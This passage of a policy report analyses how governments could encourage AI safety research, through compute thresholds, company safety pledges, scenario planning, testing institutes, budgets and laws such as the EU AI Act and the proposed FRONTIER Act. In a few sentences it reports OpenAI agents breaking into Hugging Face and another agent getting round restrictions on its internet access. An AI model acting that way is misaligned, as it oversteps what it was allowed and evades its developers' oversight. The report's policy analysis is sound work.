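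The bill is an uneven incentive for safety research. A developer can't shorten the pause by inventing a safeguard, because its length depends on how fast the government hires people and writes rules. The pause could also stop some useful research. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system while it lasted. Without an exception, that would rule out experiments like the one in which Chen and colleagues used new training data to make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 behave better.

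The incentive for safety research would be stronger after the pause. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, so a developer with convincing safeguards could expect to sell its model sooner. Research on removing capabilities from a finished model would also become valuable, since the new department would supervise such removals. But people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and such penalties may frighten companies away from anything that might count as a precursor, including models built to misbehave for research.

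Some people who share the sponsors' worries have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to a statement quoted in Roll Call. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance in what was then a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but the bill is still in committee. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 also rejects mandatory licensing before release.

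### How a computing threshold decays

A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations covers less each year as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing power. If efficiency improves *g* times a year, a capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today takes

10<sup>25</sup> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

after *t* years. The table shows two possible rates of improvement.

| Years later | Operations needed if efficiency improves 3 times a year | If it improves 6 times a year |
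|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

After two years at the slower rate, a developer could build a model the law was meant to cover with a ninth of the threshold computing power, or with a thirty-sixth at the faster rate. A model can also give better answers by using more computing power to produce them, and a threshold for training doesn't count that power.

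Sanders and Casar's yearly adjustment is meant to address this problem. To keep up, the department would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year at the slower rate, or by five-sixths at the faster one. S. 2938 would adapt less easily, because its threshold is set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and Congress has to approve any alternative definition. At a threefold yearly improvement, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need a tenth of that after about 25 months.

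However, a department that kept lowering its threshold to match these improvements would eventually be regulating university laboratories and some hobbyists. Suppose a rented chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training with 10<sup>25</sup> operations then costs about $14 million, which only a fairly serious company will spend. If training became three times as efficient each year, the same capability would cost about $57,000 after five years, even if chips got no cheaper.

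It could instead raise the threshold to follow the leading developers, whose training costs have grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, according to CFG's *AI Preparedness*. The number of companies covered would stay manageable, but capabilities that once required a charter would become available to anyone. That is reasonable if other defences are ready by then. A legislator who writes "adjusted yearly" still has to say whether the threshold should fall to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities or rise with the leading developers' spending.

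### What happened to the companies' own thresholds

Frontier developers have already adopted capability triggers for themselves. They publish lists of dangerous capabilities and promise to take certain steps if a model acquires one. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Two years later, it couldn't rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a biological-weapons risk. Anthropic didn't need to pause, because it had prepared stronger protections in advance and released the model with them.

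In 2025, CFG was unsure what would happen if a company crossed its own threshold without the safeguards in place, and thought the company might find a way to continue. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No company has such a lead in a close race, so the new policy permits Anthropic to continue when developers are most tempted to cut corners. The change makes sense if, as in Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than the whole industry would by slowing down together.

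OpenAI went further in using its trigger. Its policy ranks dangerous cyber capabilities as High or Critical. A Critical model can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 version of the policy required the company to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and on 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

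In early August, before the announcement, OpenAI couldn't yet rule out that level and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It began releasing the model to selected customers two days after the announcement. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

The trigger clearly had some effect, but OpenAI had written it, decided when a model met it and judged which safeguards were enough. Outsiders couldn't tell whether two days was quick because the company had prepared well or was in a hurry. Incidents also seem to have changed OpenAI's plans at least as much as test results did. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, it stopped much more of its work on its most capable models after another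 agent got round restrictions on its internet access. It later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. According to MeriTalk, the office said that AI companies had promised to stop if their technology outran their safeguards but had taken no meaningful steps to back up that promise. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had already paused some training. Casar made a better complaint when he told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

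A law could keep the companies' thresholds but change who applies them. The same thresholds would bind every developer, an outside body would run or check the tests, and no company could rewrite its commitments when they became expensive. Developers would then have less reason to fear that a careful decision would lose them customers to a competitor.

### Trying a rule in several futures

Before passing a rule, officials can look for weaknesses in it by asking how it would work in several possible futures. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, sets out five ways AI could develop by 2030, so that policymakers can test their assumptions and find policies that work in more than one scenario. It updates a set of scenarios from 2025. Updating is part of the method because events soon make some futures less plausible.

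To build such scenarios, CFG began with 25 factors that could affect major decisions and kept nine that were as independent as possible, such as whether AI can speed up research threefold and whether open-weight models become very powerful. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, combinations. It then discarded combinations it found implausible or irrelevant, such as an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. Four exclusion rules it gives as examples would together leave 210. CFG grouped what remained into about ten types of future, and its later work uses five.

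Those choices depend on judgement, and they can exclude a future that matters. One of the rules applies to cases without an international agreement. It drops any such case in which one developer is at least a year ahead and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. CFG regards those two conditions as incompatible, but both would hold if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, so the rule drops that future.

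The five trajectories can still show where a rule is weak. Here is how the bill's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations might do in each:

| CFG's trajectory | What happens | What happens to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and open-weight models spread | People misuse finished models with far less computing power |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Officials can apply it fairly easily to a few large companies |
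| Arms Race | The United States and China compete, and safety comes second | Officials are under pressure to raise it or exempt national projects |
| Diplomacy | An incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international rules | Rival countries can use it because inspectors can count chips |
| Takeoff | AI fully automates AI research | It may be out of date before the next yearly review |

If automated research made training 30 times as efficient in a year, for example, a model that had taken 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> by the first review. A government that expects Big AI might accept the threshold, but one that considers Takeoff a real possibility would want the department to be able to change it within weeks.

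CFG used its five trajectories to choose policies for Europe. Its evaluators scored more than forty options for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the trajectories. Each evaluator then picked a top ten, and they kept twenty options in total. Many of the options came from CFG's own earlier work, and the scores are opinions rather than measurements. The exercise is therefore more useful for identifying policies that depend on one forecast than for showing that a policy is good.

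AI-powered cyber defence does well in all five because the threat is already here. In 2025 Anthropic found attackers using Claude in a large espionage campaign. If progress slows, cheap models will still help criminals, and if it speeds up, human defenders will be too slow to respond on their own. CFG warns that a badly configured defence system can itself become a target, so governments would have to keep attacking their own systems to find weaknesses.

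Research on making models harder to misuse is the option closest to the incentives for safety research. It matters most in Plateau, where open-weight models spread, and least in Big AI, where companies already restrict access. Anyone with an open-weight model can cheaply train away its refusals. Researchers are working on ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model or make its safeguards resist later training, but these methods are at an early stage and may never work fully. Even then, the research would be useful because a government would learn that it needs other defences before such models spread.

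Most other options depend on hiring AI experts into government. This includes any rule with a trigger, since someone has to adjust the threshold and judge the tests. As an example of what can happen without such experts, CFG cites a Dutch scientific council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI and published it in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. According to CFG, the report doesn't mention large language models. CFG wants governments to pay close to industry salaries and hire much faster than usual. Even then, security clearance for sensitive work can take six to 18 months, so a government that starts recruiting only when a model crosses a threshold may have nobody cleared to examine it.

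## What have governments done so far?

By December 2026, governments had set up several bodies to study future AI, put some public money into safety work and passed a few laws that bind frontier developers. Few of these measures give a company a reason to do safety research that it wouldn't otherwise do. The EU's AI Act probably does, because its fines are large. Most US federal measures are voluntary, and most of the new money in Britain pays for the government's own testing and defences.

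A measure can be useful even if it doesn't change what companies do now. A good forecast, for example, may lead to a better law next year.

### Planning for AGI at the Pentagon

In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The committee has to forecast how today's models could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries might do with it, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. It must meet at least every three months. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part.

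It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by the end of June that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee's creation or meetings, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that it missed the deadline. By law, the department's chief digital and AI officer is a member of the committee. Stanley (2026), who held that post, described the Pentagon's AI plans to Congress in mid-May in *Written Statement for the Record* but didn't mention the committee.

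Even if the committee started on time, it could hold only three or four meetings before its report is due. It has no staff or budget, and its members include the vice chiefs of the armed services, who have plenty of other work. Basumallik and colleagues warn that members may hand the job to subordinates, who would write an acceptable report and avoid the difficult questions. But the committee continues until the end of 2027, so it would have eleven months to update its forecasts and use them.

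The committee plans for the Pentagon's own use of AI and doesn't pay or regulate developers, but it could influence them through what the Pentagon buys. The department's platform for frontier AI has more than 1.2 million users, according to Stanley, and a developer that wants the Pentagon as a customer has a reason to meet its safety requirements.

The same defence law contains the beginnings of such requirements. A Pentagon team must complete a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A separate provision requires security standards for contractors, covering dangers such as tampering with a model or its training data. But Congress set no minimum score for models to reach. It also excluded from the "major" category any system that has fewer than 500 users in the department or that the Pentagon uses only for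 research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

The framework is also slow, since it is due a year and a half after the law passed. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in that time. Meanwhile, the department's leaders are telling developers that speed matters more. A January 2026 strategy memo says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A company that reads both documents has little reason to delay a product for the Pentagon's sake.

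In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a North Carolina congressman proposed that the 2027 defence bill have the department set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" (Harrigan, 2026). Its staff would define levels of AGI, hold war games about AI emergencies and work with developers and data-centre operators to write response plans. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level training or equivalent experience, and some would spend 90 days or more working at AI companies. These staffing rules would address the shortage of expertise that slows other government work on AI.

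The initiative would also study how to protect advanced models from theft, and whether the Pentagon should run its own secure project to build AGI. The work on theft could create demand for security research, while the Pentagon project would be publicly funded capability research. Neither was law by the start of December. The full House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026), but a month later Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

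### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a second American body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. It is named after the term he has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

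At its first meeting, the group asked the president's scientific advisers for a report on AI's risks, including to cybersecurity and biosecurity. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds that the group plans a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That could give officials earlier notice of dangerous capabilities. The system would have to protect companies that report problems, as an incident trigger would.

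The group didn't discuss new laws or rules. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may instead let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards. The nuclear industry did this after Three Mile Island, but the government could back the industry's inspection body by revoking a plant's licence, and AI developers don't need a federal licence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the announcement didn't specify what authority the new group would have.

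The United Nations has a panel that only assesses the science. Its 40 researchers published their first report on 1 July 2026, according to Finlay (2026) in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. The panel can give governments a shared account of the risks, but it has no money or penalties with which to influence a developer.

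### Who tests the models

Britain's AISI is the strongest government AI testing body in Europe. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) attributes this partly to how the UK set it up. AISI started in 2023 with £100 million and exemptions from the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay, and within three months it had recruited a team of leading researchers. It later added a group that follows where AI is heading and briefs senior officials. An informed but unofficial estimate is that AISI and its parent department together have at least 300 people working on AI policy and tracking the technology.

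American testing began with agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. But the agreements covered only some frontier developers and didn't require anyone to publish the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

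If government testers find a new way round a model's safeguards, the developer has a good reason to fix the weakness before criminals find it too. That may take real research if nobody knows how to fix it. But free government tests could lead a company to do less testing of its own, much as clients in Tsoy's model cut back when the provider supplies more data.

The incentive is stronger if a bad result can delay a release. AISI needs companies' cooperation to access their models and can't order them to hold a model back. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over frontier developers that no other body had when Negele and colleagues wrote, but its starting budget was €46 million, less than half of AISI's. Its pay and hiring rules also make it harder to recruit technical experts quickly, and it has no mandate to work on defence or national security.

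The EU's member states don't make up for this. At the end of 2025, only France among them had an AI safety institute, which it had assembled from existing organisations. Some critics thought this arrangement would cause rivalries and that the institute's budget was less secure than AISI's. Germany had AI experts in many ministries but no institute, and many of its best-qualified scientists worked in Silicon Valley or for other countries' institutes.

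Negele and colleagues conclude that European leaders risk knowing too little about frontier AI to make good policy. They want the president of the European Commission to request a report on preparing for AGI. Several of them work at CFG, which campaigns for such preparation, and their evidence stops in November 2025. But their comparison of budgets and powers doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. An office that can fine a developer needs people who can judge the developer's safety evidence.

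### What Britain is paying for

The UK announced more money for this work on 24 October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI is to receive an additional £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. These are the main sums in the package:

| What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|
| AISI, for testing and research | £120 million |
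| A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats | £100 million |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million |
| A centre that uses AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| AI agents that defend against cyberattacks | £60 million |
| Investment in British AI, including robotics | £120 million |
| An institute to study AI's economic effects | £23 million |

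The breakdown comes from Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* and, for the last two rows, Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026). The first five rows add up to £415 million, of which 71% goes to defences against biological and cyber attacks. These defences can work even if a developer's safeguards fail or a criminal uses an open-weight model, but they don't give the developer a reason to improve its safeguards.

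OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biological laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, two-thirds of the "up to £300mn" in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Credits cost a developer less than the same amount in cash, because it pays only for the computing power, which costs less than what customers are charged. They also bring in scientists who may later become paying customers. The companies may also have good motives, but the laboratory will depend on them for much of its support while studying dangers that their models could increase.

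AISI's new £120 million could produce research that developers use. AISI already funds outside work through the Alignment Project, and the new money would pay for about 267 grants if all of it went to grants of the same average size as the project's first ones. Some of it will go to AISI's own testing. Grants can pay for research that companies neglect, but they don't change the companies' reasons for neglecting it, so AISI has to keep funding it.

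UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That averages £400 million a year and covers AI research in general, including applications in medicine and transport. AISI's earlier Challenge Fund was worth £5 million in total, enough for 25 grants of the maximum £200,000 (SC Magazine UK, *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*).

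### AISI's money beside the companies' money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about 4,500 times AISI's additional £120 million, which is about $161 million at the exchange rate Reid uses.

This comparison is very rough. The $725 billion is for one year, while AISI's money may be spread over several. Most of the companies' money buys data centres and equipment, which mainly serve customers and are also used for products other than frontier AI. AISI's money pays for testing and research, where staff make up more of the cost. The four companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, though they supply much of the computing power that both use. A government could pay for a large share of the world's safety research without matching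 any of this investment.

AISI's new £120 million looks much bigger when compared with the number of people working on AI safety. If a researcher costs £300,000 a year, including some computing power, the money would pay for 400 researchers for one year, or 100 for four years. Glass.ai counted 373 full-time safety staff at four frontier developers. Even if that count was too low, one government could noticeably increase the number of people doing this work, though finding them would probably be harder than paying them.

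### Other countries' budgets

Other safety institutes have less money. Canada set up its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre that had started with S$50 million in 2022. Japan's institute is part of a larger public technology agency, and China's counterpart is a network of existing research organisations, so their safety spending is harder to separate from their other spending.

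A total for China's funding of safety research would be useful, because Western officials often point to Chinese competition to justify their caution about regulation. Stanley instead cites experts' estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150 billion to $300 billion in the energy and computing capacity that AI needs. Those estimates are strong evidence of China's interest in AI capability, but they don't cover its safety research.

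The US administration has similar priorities. For 2027 it requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress hadn't approved the request, which is about 285 times AISI's additional money. By contrast, the government's main order on AI security relies on existing budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service also notes that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for 2027 funds for the new clearinghouse it has to run.

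### The rules in force and the rules in waiting

The main rules and proposals differ a lot in how much a company could lose by neglecting safety:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a negligent developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, but its review is voluntary | No penalty under the order |
| White House Accord | Six companies have signed it | Embarrassment |
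| EU AI Act | Fines on frontier developers possible since August | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July; audits start in 2028 | A critical audit |
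| FRONTIER Act | A bill in the House | An order to suspend its model |

### Executive Order 14409 and its voluntary review

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defence against hackers, but one section sets up a review of new models. Officials must develop a secret test of how good a model is at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

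Safety research makes almost no difference to how the order treats a company. The order covers models based on what they can do, so a developer with excellent safeguards faces the same review as one with none. If the reviewers find a serious weakness, the developer can still release the model. The order also states that its section on these reviews doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

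A secret test is harder for companies to game than a published one. But researchers can't easily work towards a test they haven't seen, and the order only lets officials share results "as appropriate". In 30 days, a developer could fix a particular jailbreak or restrict who can use a model, but couldn't complete research that takes years.

The Congressional Research Service identifies further gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and the review could be too short to find dangers. The Service also says the new order gives more attention to protecting computers from attack, and less to the behaviour of AI systems, than the Biden administration's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

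The order may increase research on defence by directing budget officials to look for existing grant programmes that could fund AI tools for finding software flaws. It also creates a clearinghouse where the government and companies can coordinate repairs. These measures help defend against cyberattacks but do little for research on whether a model is under its developer's control.

A related memorandum from the same week goes further, directing national security agencies to make sure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A developer that fails to meet that condition could lose government sales. The memorandum also directs the agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, but there is no accepted test of whether such a model is controllable.

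The administration has also gone further than voluntary review. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other developers now have reason to fear the same, and a suspension could cost them far more than a fine. Unless the government publishes a standard, they can't easily tell which safeguards would prevent a suspension, and a company might reasonably spend as much on its relations with the White House as on research.

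### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. They also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, according to CBS News.

The signatories include the five largest frontier developers. This improves on NIST's earlier agreements with two of them, because a company loses less by being careful if its rivals are careful too. An outside audit could also make a company do work it would otherwise have skipped, especially if its board reads the result.

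However, the accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. It sets no fine for failing an audit, so a company that fails risks only its reputation, and only if outsiders learn the result. A company can also interpret a one-page promise in its own favor, as OpenAI could with its promise of 20% of its computing power.

The accord could still lead to research if the companies use their meetings to agree on common tests and share the cost of developing them. Sharing the cost would help with spillovers even without a penalty. But the companies would have to share methods with their closest competitors, and the accord can't force them to do that.

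### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must test the model (including by having people attack it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it.

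The possible fine is large enough to justify spending on safety research. A company with $40 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $1.2 billion. If neglecting safety raised its chance of receiving that fine by 30 percentage points, research that removed this added risk would be worth $360 million to the company, before counting the sales it would lose if the Commission withdrew its model. If the AI Office could hardly tell careful developers from careless ones, and neglect raised the chance by only one percentage point, the research would be worth $12 million. The expertise that Negele and colleagues found lacking therefore matters as much as the size of the fine.

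The act requires developers to test their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, so the duty grows as methods improve, without an amendment. But a company that develops a better test may raise the standard for itself and everyone else, so it may prefer to let a university or AISI develop the test, or to use a method that already exists. The act therefore gives companies more reason to apply known safeguards than to look for new ones.

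Its effect on research about future systems is also uncertain because it mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. Its coverage is less clear when a developer uses a model only internally for months, for example to speed up its own research.

### State laws in America

California and New York mainly require large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 also lets the state fine a company for breaking its own published safety policy, so a promise to do research has more force than before.

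But $1 million is very little for a frontier developer. A company that expects to be fined the maximum once if it neglects safety, and not at all otherwise, would spend at most $1 million on research to avoid the fine. The method for detecting deception in the earlier example cost $30 million. A company can also avoid breaking its policy by promising less in it, which costs nothing. The laws probably influence companies more by giving information to customers, journalists and courts than by imposing fines.

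Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which will give outsiders better evidence. If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own plan, the company will mostly improve its record-keeping. If they also assess whether the plan is adequate, the company may have to find out how to control systems it expects to build by 2028.

Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. Under SB 813, as introduced, private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would certify AI systems, and developers of certified systems would have a legal defence if sued for injury or damage. A company that feared large lawsuits would value that defence highly, so certifiers could require serious research in return. But certifiers could also attract more customers by requiring less, and the defence would weaken the incentive for safety that liability provides.

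In its original form, AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report their misconduct. It didn't require developers to hire auditors, so its value would have depended on laws that create demand for audits, like the one in Illinois, and on someone developing tests good enough for auditors to use.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal for binding rules is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026. It would require frontier developers to report incidents, assess safety continually and submit to independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill has eleven co-sponsors from both parties.

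The bill's strongest incentive is an emergency power. If a model presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The power would therefore cover internal models, which the EU's law does not clearly cover. If a model earns $1 billion a month and its developer sees a 10% chance of a three-month suspension, research that halves that chance is worth $150 million to the developer in expected revenue.

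That incentive is strongest when the danger is close. A company that starts a four-year research programme today can't expect it to prevent a suspension next year, and the secretary couldn't suspend a model because it might lead to a dangerous one later. Encouraging longer research would be left to the bill's audits, which could do so only if the auditors asked what the company is doing about its next systems as well as its present ones.

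Lawmakers have kept changing the bill in response to events. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems and pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Containment suits a technology-forcing rule because it is a narrow goal that inspectors can measure.

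By the end of November, Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was working on a broader version that Obernolte hadn't yet accepted, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and override only those state laws that are less strict. It would also require developers to disclose how far their AI systems build new models with little human involvement, and to let auditors examine this.

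That last change would come closest to requiring preparation for systems that don't exist yet. METR could study AI's role in Anthropic's research only on the company's terms. A developer under a legal duty would need records and tests good enough to satisfy an auditor, and someone would have to invent some of the tests.

Other bills would rely on lawsuits or standards. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, which would give developers a reason to prevent it before regulators write any rules. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead the testing and verification of models. None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027.

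## Why have governments not done more?

Members of Congress have heard the warnings about AI, and some have repeated them. At a roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The Associated Press's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) also reports that Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place. By early December, Congress still hadn't passed a law binding frontier developers.

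There are at least six explanations for this, and they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Voters don't reward prevention | Governments act after visible harm, and pay for relief more readily than for research |
| The experts work for the companies | Governments with their own experts do more, and others depend on what companies tell them |
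| Governments fear losing a race with China | They reject anything that slows a release, but accept measures that cost no time |
| Companies lobby | Proposals change in the direction the companies ask for |
| Committees and agencies guard their territory | Bills multiply and stall, even when most lawmakers want one |
| Restraint is the right policy | Governments wait for evidence of a danger and then act narrowly |

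Several of these could be true at once, and a politician may give one reason while acting on another.

### What voters reward

Some of the most direct evidence about how voters respond to prevention comes from American floods, storms and earthquakes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 across the country's roughly 3,100 counties. It divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning.

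For each county and election, they estimated how the share of the vote for the president's party varied with damage and spending over the previous three years. In simplified form, the equation is

vote = county + year + *β*₁ × damage + *β*₂ × relief + *β*₃ × preparedness + *β*₄ × previous vote.

The county term removes lasting differences between places, such as some counties always voting Republican. The year term removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The equation then shows whether the president's party did better than usual in counties that received more money than usual.

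Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no measurable effect. They repeated the estimate five times, leaving out a different election each time, and the estimated effect of preparedness spending was never clearly different from zero.

Preparedness spending nevertheless saved far more than it cost. Raising it by 1% over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.1%. That reduction was large relative to the extra spending, because disasters caused about $16.5 billion of damage a year, roughly 85 times what the government spent on preparing for them. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra dollar of preparedness spending prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

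The government mostly spent money on what voters rewarded. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 that had fallen to one cent, or five cents including grants to fire services that were mostly meant for terrorism preparedness. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that preparedness spending had fallen relative to relief partly because critics of the response to disasters such as Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help the victims.

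Safety research is at a political disadvantage because voters can't see the harm it prevents. If research that a government funds in 2026 prevents an attack in 2031, voters won't know that there would have been an attack. Levees have the same disadvantage compared with direct payments. A farmer who receives a cheque knows whom to thank, but a family whose house stayed dry can't see the flood that a levee prevented, and the president who paid for the levee may have left office years before.

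The $15 estimate can't be applied to AI, though. Healy and Malhotra could calculate it because American counties suffer storms and floods repeatedly, which let them compare damage after different amounts of preparation. Nobody has that kind of record for AI catastrophes.

Voters may also be easier to persuade than the election results suggest. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) summarises later research which found that people oppose preparedness spending mainly because they don't know about its advantages or misunderstand them, not because they lack experience with disasters. If the same is true of AI, an accident won't create support for safety research unless someone explains what the research could have prevented.

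### Who employs the experts

Even a government that wants to pay for prevention needs people who know what to fund. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that a handful of companies have most of the technical expertise in advanced AI. This is unusual for a technology so important to national security. Government laboratories built the first nuclear weapons, and a defence agency's research led to the early internet. But private companies developed modern AI, and own almost 94% of the computing power in the United States.

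Officials therefore depend on companies to tell them what new models can do. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary arrangements to become less reliable as companies have more to lose by being open. But the companies lack national security expertise. They may know better than anyone how their model answers questions about pathogens without knowing which answers would help a weapons programme.

CNAS recommends making CAISI, the American testing body, the lead agency for AI risks and funding it adequately. It also recommends that officials plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. Such a plan would shorten *d*, the time a government needs to put an incentive in place, without imposing anything on companies yet.

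However, governments lack experts partly because of their own earlier decisions, since Britain hired them quickly once it had relaxed its pay rules for AISI. Even with these experts, Britain has so far produced far more tests than legal duties for developers. A lack of experts can explain why a government writes a bad rule or waits for a company to warn it of a danger. It explains less well why a government doesn't fund research, since a panel of outside scientists can choose the projects.

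### The race with China

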